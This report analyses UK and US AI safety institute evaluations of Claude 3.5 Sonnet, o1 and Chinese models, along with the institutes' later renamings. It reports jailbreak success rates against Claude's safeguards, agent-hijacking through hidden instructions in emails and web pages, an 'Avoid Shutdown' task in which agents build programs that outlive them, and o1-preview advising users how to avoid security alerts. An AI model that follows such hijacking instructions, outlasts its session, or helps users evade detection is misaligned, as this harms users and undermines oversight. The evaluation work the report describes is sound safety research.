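Agents were vulnerable too. UK AISI had built a test called AgentHarm with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which a model uses simulated tools to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. On this test, another attack raised compliance from 12.9% to 84.4%. The harm score, which also reflects how well the model did the task, rose from 5.8% to 70.6%.

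The upgraded model resisted some attacks better than its predecessor and others worse. The main attack succeeded less often than it had on the June version, where it worked in 98.7% of single attempts on HarmBench. A third attack succeeded at least once in five attempts on 60.7% of requests, up from 35.7%. A fourth succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 19% of requests, down from 53%. UK AISI warned that an attack may do worse on a newer model simply because it was tuned on an older one, which would not make the newer model more robust in general.

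US AISI rated the helpfulness of the answers from 1 (useless) to 5 (exceptional). Without an attack, 98% of answers scored 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half scored 4 or 5, and a 4 required comprehensive and accurate details. One of the four was UK AISI's main attack, so the two institutes' findings are not fully independent.

The marker was an unreleased version of the upgraded Claude that did not refuse requests. US AISI chose it because an ordinary model might have refused to grade the worst material. Staff also graded 50 responses by hand. The final version of the marker gave the same score on 32 of them and came within one point on 47. That agreement is close enough to show that the safeguards often failed, though staff graded without a written standard and had used the same 50 responses to improve the marker.

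### What the blog post left out

In the blog post, US AISI and UK AISI wrote that public jailbreaks defeated the safeguards "in most cases" in the US tests, and that the safeguards could be "routinely circumvented" in the UK tests. They described both findings as "consistent with prior research" on other AI systems.

The phrase "routinely circumvented" is fair and clearly critical. The post softens the findings mostly by omission. The institutes gave percentages for hacking and software tasks but none for safeguards, so a reader can't tell whether "routinely" means a third of requests or 98%. They also left out UK AISI's conclusion that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions. And they didn't mention that attacks on the June version still worked on the October version without any changes, so someone who had already broken the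 old model could break the new one with almost no extra work.

The comparison with earlier research is accurate, since all four models that UK AISI attacked in May complied with almost every request. But it makes a finding about Anthropic's product sound like a fact about the whole industry. The institutes attacked only the two Claude models in this exercise, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's safeguards were any better.

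The post also simplified the capability results. It warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error but did not say which ones, and they include both of its headline comparisons on hacking. It also called UK AISI's software and reasoning tests "privately developed", but according to the technical report, just over half of the task groups came from METR, and some tasks were public, so models may have trained on the answers.

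### An alarmed reading

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* (2024), published the next day by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called dangerous capabilities and weak safety mechanisms "a terrible combination". It pointed out that the model, with tools, could match and sometimes beat experts at manipulating DNA and protein sequences, which might help someone engineer a pathogen. It also noted that public jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards. The group argued that in any other industry, a product that failed key safety tests would face a recall. It also worried about developers less careful than Anthropic, and asked Congress to give US AISI a formal legal basis.

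The biological half of this argument is too strong for the evidence. The model scored slightly higher than experts on one set of multiple-choice questions, but significantly lower on the cloning and laboratory protocol sets, which US AISI had named, along with the sequence set, as those that might matter most for biological risk. These results don't show that the model could guide a novice through laboratory work. UK AISI's unpublished findings might have indicated lower or higher risk.

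The group's claims about safeguards were better supported. The institutes' main caveat was that they had little time and real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards, which is a reason for more concern. They also said the results couldn't settle the overall risk, because they hadn't tested the measures outside the model that developers and others can use to prevent misuse. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the product as a whole was dangerous, but it doesn't make the model's refusals any harder to bypass. The comparison with a recall is weak for a different reason. A recall needs a standard that the product has failed, and the institutes had set none and said they weren't judging whether the model was fit for release.

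Anthropic later brought in both institutes to work on this problem. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, they tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release.

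## December 2024: the joint test of OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI published their second joint report on 18 December 2024. It covered OpenAI's o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had released the model 13 days earlier, and OpenAI (2024) had mentioned the test in the system card but left out the results. The institutes again published a long technical report and a short blog post, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In the post, they concluded that o1 was largely "on par with the reference models tested", except for some extra ability in cryptography. The reference models were o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

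| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking, Cybench (Pass@10) | 45% | 35% (upgraded Claude, o1-preview) |
| US hacking, Cybench (single attempt) | 34.5% | 29.8% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK hacking, non-expert level (Pass@10) | 79% | 90% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK hacking, apprentice level (Pass@10) | 36% or 46% | 46% (upgraded Claude) |
| US machine-learning engineering | 48% | 49% (upgraded Claude, o1-preview) |
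| UK software engineering | 50% | 67% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK machine learning | 2% | 2% (upgraded Claude) |
| UK general reasoning | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

### What changed since November

The institutes reused most of the tasks from November but dropped the safeguard tests, in which known jailbreaks had worked on Claude. Readers therefore couldn't compare OpenAI's safeguards with Anthropic's. The institutes gave no reason for the omission. A possible reason is that the version of o1 they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release, so attacks on it would have revealed little about the finished product.

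That early version also had trouble using tools and formatting its output, which is a serious handicap for an agent because the scaffold can only run commands it can parse. Staff adjusted the prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors. Some problems remained after a full run of the tests, so staff went back to the practice tasks, made more fixes and ran all the tests again.

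US AISI also brought in specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, to read transcripts of the hacking attempts alongside its own staff. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the tasks were, and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real attacks. The institutes didn't publish those opinions, which is a pity because the scores alone can't show whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

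### Eighteen tasks against fourteen

o1 appeared to lead most clearly on Cybench, where it solved 18 of the 40 tasks (45%) at least once in ten attempts, while the upgraded Claude and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). Whether this shows that o1 is better at hacking depends on how much of the gap could be due to chance.

One way to check is to compare the standard errors. When every task scores either one or zero, the standard error depends only on the score *p* and the number of tasks *n*:

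SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1))

The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or 8.0 percentage points, for o1 and 7.6 points for the best reference models. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be √(8.0² + 7.6²), or about 11 points. The observed gap of 10 points is smaller than that, so by this measure it is unremarkable.

But the scores aren't independent, because both models attempted the same 40 tasks. Much of each standard error comes from the mix of easy and very hard tasks, which affects both models in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that testers also report the question-by-question differences between models. o1 solved all 14 tasks that the best reference model solved, plus four more, and both failed the other 22. The standard error of this paired difference is about 4.8 points, which makes o1's lead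 2.1 standard errors. That would usually count as statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04).

That result is too optimistic because it relies on the average difference roughly following a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the difference depends on four tasks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that methods of this kind usually make the error bars much too small on small benchmarks, and advise against using them with fewer than a few hundred questions.

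A sign test avoids the problem. If the two models are equally good, each task that only one of them solves is equally likely to be solved by either. The chance that o1 solves all four such tasks is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts the case where the other model solves all four, so equally good models would produce a split this lopsided one time in eight (p = 0.125). To get below the usual threshold of 0.05, o1 would have needed to solve six tasks that the other model failed, and fail none that the other model solved.

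The result is mild evidence that o1 was better at tasks like these. It can't establish that o1 was better at hacking in general or that the models were equal, since a test of 40 tasks would often miss a real difference. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 post on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Accuracy on the wider population matters more here because the concern is about attacks in general, not 40 tasks from past competitions.

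o1's score of 18 solved tasks also depends partly on luck, because it solved two of them in only one of ten attempts. If its true success rate on such a task is 10%, it would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Failing both tasks would have lowered its score to 16.

### How strong was the cryptography finding?

o1 solved three tasks that none of the reference models solved, all involving cryptography. It solved one of them, "Permuted", in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. The four reference models failed all 40 of their combined attempts at Permuted, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference on that task.

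That is still only one task. It is also not very surprising that all three were cryptographic, since 12 of the 25 tasks that no reference model solved were in that category. Three tasks picked at random from those 25 would all be cryptographic about one time in ten.

UK AISI's hacking tests provided no further support. Among the tasks that involved finding or exploiting vulnerabilities, o1 solved none that all the reference models had failed, and the upgraded Claude solved one at practitioner level that o1 didn't. UK AISI also reported one worrying observation about o1-preview that isn't in the blog post. When o1-preview recommended a hacking technique, it could warn the user that the technique might set off security alerts and advise on how to avoid them. UK AISI thought o1 could probably do the same, but inferred this from its scores on other tasks.

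### A larger gap in the other direction

In UK AISI's software engineering tests, o1 trailed the upgraded Claude by 17 points, a bigger gap than its lead on Cybench. The 50% and 67% are averages over seven groups of tasks, and o1 did especially badly in one of them, "Bugged Tools", where the agent has to get correct answers from tools that may malfunction. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts, compared with 72% for Claude and 73% for the older o1-preview. Without that group, o1 would have averaged 54% and Claude 66%. (In its list of tasks, UK AISI put Bugged Tools under general reasoning, but the published averages only work out if it counts as software engineering.)

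The faulty tool use is an obvious possible cause of the low score, though UK AISI didn't say whether it was responsible. Staff had also debugged the scaffold for these tests using Claude and GPT-4o, which may have put o1 at a disadvantage.

Claude beat o1 in six of the seven groups. A sign test on six against one gives p = 0.125, the same as on Cybench, so the evidence that o1 was worse at the UK's software tasks is about as strong as the evidence that it was better at the American hacking tasks. The institutes gave both sets of figures in the blog post but named only cryptography as an exception to parity. That choice is defensible, because a new dangerous ability matters more to a safety institute than a weakness in programming, and the Permuted result was solid. But a reader who sees only the headline conclusion would not learn that o1's largest gap was a deficit.

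In "Avoid Shutdown", one of the seven groups, the agent has to write a program that keeps working after the agent itself has stopped, while an adversary tries to interfere. o1 managed this in 11% of attempts and Claude in 21%. The name is misleading, because the group doesn't test whether a model resists being switched off.

The other two comparisons were nearly tied. On general reasoning, o1 scored 57% and o1-preview 58%. On US AISI's machine-learning tasks, o1 scored 48% and o1-preview 49%, with standard errors of four to seven points. When US AISI counted only each model's best result in ten attempts, o1 scored 81% and o1-preview 78%.

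### Figures that don't match

The technical report contains two different scores for o1 on the UK's apprentice-level hacking tasks. o1 scores 46% in the overview, level with the best reference model, but 36% in the detailed results, where the upgraded Claude scores 46%. The blog post also gives 36% for o1, and NIST kept that figure when it updated the page in February 2025.

Neither document explains why the figures differ, and the lower one, 36%, doesn't match any whole number of tasks. According to the detailed results, there were 13 tasks at this level, so solving four would give 31%, five 38% and six 46%. Depending on which figure is right, o1 was either level with Claude or ten points behind it. With so few tasks, the standard error is about 14 points, so the results are weak evidence of a difference between the models either way.

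Claude's score also rose, from five of 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%) in November to six of 13 (46%) in December. The suite had 47 tasks both times. The institutes tested a pre-release version of the upgraded Claude in November and the public version in December. They didn't say which task had left the apprentice group, or whether the rise came from the model, the scaffold or luck. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, reports that one model's scores on two tests can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Claude's rise from November to December was as large as its December lead over o1 in the blog post.

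Scores on the American machine-learning tests changed more, and in the opposite direction. The upgraded Claude fell from 57% in November to 49% in December, and the June version from 46% to 30%. Between the two tests, US AISI had raised the number of attempts from five to ten and the message limit from 60 to 100. It also wrote that it had used nine tasks, but the December table has only eight, and the averages match those eight. The missing task, on predicting house prices, can't account for the fall, because without it the upgraded Claude's November average would have been 58%. US AISI gave no explanation.

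These shifts make it risky to compare scores from different reports, even when the test has the same name. When US AISI ran o1 and Claude under the same conditions, they were practically level, even though o1's 48% was well below Claude's 57% from November.

### Biology

With help from specialists at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security, US AISI gave o1 the same five sets of LAB-Bench questions it had given Claude. It found o1 broadly comparable to the best reference models. o1 appeared weaker than human experts on four of the sets and similar to them on the fifth, which tested reading tables. With software tools, it did much better on questions about DNA and protein sequences and came close to the experts.

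US AISI also tried a new way of scoring the 33 cloning questions. It asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer. With tools and this majority vote, o1 matched the experts. A user could take a majority vote without knowing the right answer, so this is a more realistic measure than Pass@N for work that is hard to check. US AISI didn't try it on the 600 sequence questions because of the cost. The institutes left the cloning result out of their blog post, which, unlike November's, contains no comparison with human experts in biology.

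In another experiment, US AISI followed November's recommendation to use open-ended questions. It rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the models had to produce their own answers. In four of the five groups, scores were generally lower than on the multiple-choice versions, which suggests that the answer options had been helping. But many of o1's mistakes were tiny, such as answering 380 when the correct length of a DNA fragment was 379. The marking counted such answers as wrong, so the lower scores exaggerate how far o1 was from understanding the problems.

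US AISI wrote that it remained uncertain how these abilities would translate into real-world risk. UK AISI again withheld its own findings in biology.

### Why the scores are a floor

o1's faulty tool use could make it fail at tasks within its ability, so its scores set a lower limit on what it could do. The institutes acknowledged that a version "better optimized for tool use" might do better on many tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. UK AISI added that it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's hacking abilities. It had tried only one type of scaffold, and it wrote that more time and manual probing would have given better results.

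The Cybench runs are another sign that o1 could have scored higher. The other models had mostly levelled off before the limit of 100 messages per attempt, but o1 was still solving additional tasks, so a higher limit would probably have helped it more.

METR had run into the same difficulty with o1-preview. It found that o1-preview didn't outperform the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" the model's capabilities.

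Even this floor could be too high, because agents can cheat by looking up solutions to the Cybench tasks online. US AISI, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, later searched its Cybench transcripts for this kind of cheating. According to NIST, it found only o3 and GPT-5, both newer than o1, solving tasks this way. The floor also describes what the model could do, which may differ from what users could get from it, because the public version had extra protections and might have refused some of the tasks.

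The version that OpenAI released did better than its rivals on other tests. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page that combines results from many public benchmarks, gives it an overall score of 141, against 135 for o1-preview and 133 for the upgraded Claude. It ranked first of the 86 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the time, though by mid-2026 it had fallen to 124th of 248. Those benchmarks include a lot of mathematics and science, so they don't prove that the released model was better at hacking than the one the institutes tested. But they are a reason not to assume that "on par" describes the released model.

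## How the 2025 changes of name and mission affected what was published

The o1 report was the two institutes' last joint report on an American model. Less than six months later, both had new names and new instructions from their governments. The dates don't fit well with the idea that the new instructions ended the joint reports.

### Britain's move from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. His department wrote in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would also assess frontier models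 with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter to the chair of the Commons technology committee. He said that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, so loss of human control remained on the institute's agenda under its new name.

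Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The 2024 reports mostly support them, since none contained results on bias or free speech. The Home Office was also working with the institute before the new team existed, and had advised on the criminal requests that UK AISI sent to Claude in 2024. The change mainly ruled out future work on bias, and ended little of the work in these reports.

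Critics were more worried about the institute's partners. The AI Now Institute, in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. It argued that such use brings security risks of its own, because the models have cyber vulnerabilities. That objection is to how governments use AI, and has little bearing on whether the institute's test results would suffer. The press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research, which is a more direct reason for concern about independence. Although a different government unit made the agreement, it gave ministers another reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models UK AISI tests.

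The AI Security Institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government.

### The American institute's new tasks

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that US AISI would become CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would stay inside NIST. Its main tasks were to:

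- help industry develop guidelines and voluntary standards for secure AI systems;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
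- look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help secure American dominance of international AI standards.

The second task closely resembles what US AISI was already doing, but the attention to adversaries' models and the lobbying against foreign regulation were a change from the work it published in 2024.

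The list doesn't mention publishing results. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does, but only for Chinese frontier models. In it, the administration told CAISI to research and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of these models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, later quoted the instruction to Lutnick.

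Outsiders disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, instead welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". On testing, the list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view, but later events fit Carvao's view better on public accountability.

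### New agreements and three directors

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to the 2024 arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its director, Chris Fall, said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the agreements would help CAISI expand its work "at a critical moment". Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal doesn't show that the agreements had ended.

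Fall had only just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the administration removed in April after four days in the job. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to public reports

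On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which assigned some testing of frontier models to other agencies. It directed the Treasury secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA to build a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good models are at hacking. These officials also set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they first release it to selected "trusted partners". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

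The NSA had helped with cyber tests before, when its specialists read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, but US AISI published those scores. CAISI's own mandate covers unclassified evaluations, and the order moves the most sensitive cyber tests into a classified process, so the public is unlikely to see their results.

It also has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that nobody outside would be able to catch errors. Liu proposed using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on the developers for money. This would improve the checking but take extra time, and the results could still stay secret.

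A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would continue testing internally. The directive came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* and Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* both relay the Journal's story, so both rest on its unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, and told the Journal that carrying out the president's AI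 agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

The security argument has some force for details of methods, which might help attackers, but it is weaker for scores. UK AISI had already published an evaluation of Mythos Preview's hacking abilities that spring, so the US could keep little about that model secret by not publishing.

Opposition came from both parties. Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

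CAISI soon resumed publishing, at least about Chinese models. NIST's list of its publications includes assessments of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June; Kimi K3, another Chinese model from July, which CAISI assessed jointly with UK AISI; and GLM-5.3, which followed in August. But Khanna complained in August that, according to press reports, the latest evaluations no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, the subject on which the Action Plan had asked for publication.

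The Associated Press's statement in November that the American body "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad, given NIST's list. Only reports on American models are missing, and they had already been missing for about 18 months when the halt began.

The wider testing framework also remained secret. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month the administration reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. But the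 administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A third name

By late October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the center's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

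The body's latest publications are about methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, open for comment until February 2027. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the American body. The questions concern knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models typically answered about half correctly, and the best about 67%. Even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they usually answered it.

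The government chose chemistry as DualChem's subject, but Scale produced the results. Their partnership began in February 2025, before the first American renaming, so DualChem is a poor example of the effects of the new names.

NIST also runs a separate testing programme, unveiled in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as a way to grade models' performance on data that only NIST provides. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) lists quantum science, genomics and public safety as the subjects of its first phase. The programme does not replace the missing reports on hacking and biological weapons.

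### The record before and after

The table leaves out guidelines and other publications on method.

| | 2024 | After the renamings, to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint reports on American models | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | None |
| Aggregate reports | UK results for five unnamed models | UK *Frontier AI Trends Report* |
| Reports on foreign models | None by name | US reports on DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and a joint report on Kimi K3 |
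| UK's own reports on named American models | None | Reports including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |
| Domains in US reports | Biology, hacking, AI development, safeguards | General ability, hacking and security flaws, and for a time censorship |
| Domains in UK reports | Biology, chemistry, hacking, software, safeguards | Much the same in the Trends Report, hacking in the reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 |

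The renamings are a weak explanation for the biggest loss, the end of the joint reports on American models. NIST lists no such report between the o1 test and Lutnick's announcement. The change of American government in January 2025 is a likelier turning point, though this is only an inference from the dates. Neither renaming announcement mentions an end to joint reports, and both kept testing as a central task. Testing continued, for example on Anthropic's jailbreak defences. The companies still gave the institutes access, but readers now had to rely on the companies to describe what the institutes had done.

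For the American reports on Chinese models, the link to the new mission is much stronger. The tasks set in June 2025 included assessing adversary systems, and the Action Plan called for publication. Chinese models were also becoming more capable, so the old institute might well have tested them too, as UK AISI did with Kimi K3. The mandate better explains the imbalance in what CAISI published. A body instructed to promote American innovation has a reason to publicise the weaknesses of Chinese models and little reason to publicise those of American ones. This incentive affects which scores the public sees, but it is not evidence that the scores are wrong.

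The arrival of models that could complete long simulated attacks explains the timing of UK AISI's reports on named American models better than the institute's renaming does. The reports came more than a year after the renaming, and the February 2025 announcement did not promise greater openness. Their focus on hacking suits a security institute, but hacking was already a main subject in 2024.

The UK and US governments both invoked national security, but a focus on security is compatible with either publishing test results or withholding them. In spring 2026 UK AISI was publishing results on the hacking abilities of American models, and in June the White House reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing reports of this kind.

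### The international network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings the two bodies together with their counterparts in other countries, also dropped "safety" from its name. In its first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* says the institutes were exploring questions of method rather than trying to produce "novel or safety-oriented results". Two of the three public benchmarks were probably too easy to separate leading models, which the institutes accepted because they mainly wanted to practise testing together.

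On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first measured 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams compared their code and logs and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its final answers in different ways. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

The gap was wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text. For this test, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain scored the model at 73.3%, Singapore at 77.5% and the United States at 82.7%. The American team had spent more time tuning its prompt and had let the model reason before answering. The British and American scores had error margins of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so chance can't explain the difference of more than nine points between them. Comparing one institute's score for a model with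 another institute's score for a different model would therefore be misleading.

The third test covered 14 languages, and only the American team ran it. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The team had written its worked examples in English for every language, and the network suggested writing them in each language next time.

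In 2025 the network held an exercise on testing AI agents. The exercise was again about method, and the network said it offered no new findings about the models. The network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, a name that describes the 2024 pilot better than the old one did. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement.

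## US government evaluations of Chinese models

A former State Department official wrote in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that the American institute tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the results then languished because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive. CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025, two months after the AI Action Plan called for such reports. It had published five more by September 2026, one of them jointly with UK AISI.

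### DeepSeek against four American models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

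The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. CAISI found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved "over 20% more tasks". On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Opus 4 scored 66.7% and V3.1 scored 54.8%, according to a table CAISI published that December. Opus 4 therefore solved 22% more tasks, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gap was much wider on the Cybench hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40%.

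CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. That model was GPT-5-mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The finding shows that a cheaper American alternative existed, but CAISI makes the broader claim in its summary that DeepSeek's models lag behind American models in cost.

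The security evaluations included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads while it works, such as an email or a web page, to make it do something its user never asked for. NIST had earlier tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated offices, travel bookings, Slack chats and bank accounts. In the 2025 evaluation, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the malicious instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often agents were hijacked, since it could mean 6% against 0.5% or 96% against 8%.

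CAISI found that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The gap is too large to dismiss, but the 2024 test of Claude had shown that an American model can also have a high compliance rate under attack. CAISI used a well-known technique that American developers had probably prepared for, so the 8% doesn't show how well American models would resist an attack designed for them.

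The last test measured how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives when asked politically sensitive questions. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the absolute rates were fairly low, at 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek's models, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models.

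### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025 CAISI published a short evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The difference was more than modest on CVE-Bench, another hacking benchmark, where Kimi scored 50.5% and V3.1 scored 36.7%. On one set of mathematics problems, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. CAISI didn't say how many months Kimi lagged behind US models overall.

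Kimi's political answers depended heavily on the language. It agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, similar to R1-0528, but only 7% in English, and it was minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these percentages can't be compared with those from September. The results for Kimi contradict the former official's claim in Just Security that CAISI had found each new Chinese model more ideologically aligned than the last, in both English and Chinese.

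The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1 May 2026, contained a much more precise claim. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months, since they put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A selection of CAISI's scores shows how both could come from honest tests:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
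|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

V4 was close to the American models, or ahead of one, on the last three benchmarks and far behind on the first three, which DeepSeek had not included in its own report. PortBench is private and the ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public, so both would have been harder for a developer to train for. Leaked answers could explain the pattern, but so could the fact that scores above 90% leave little room for a better model to score higher. CAISI said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, which is a good safeguard against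 choosing the ones that make a rival look bad. The hacking score is less certain, since CAISI estimated V4's 32% from a subset of the tasks.

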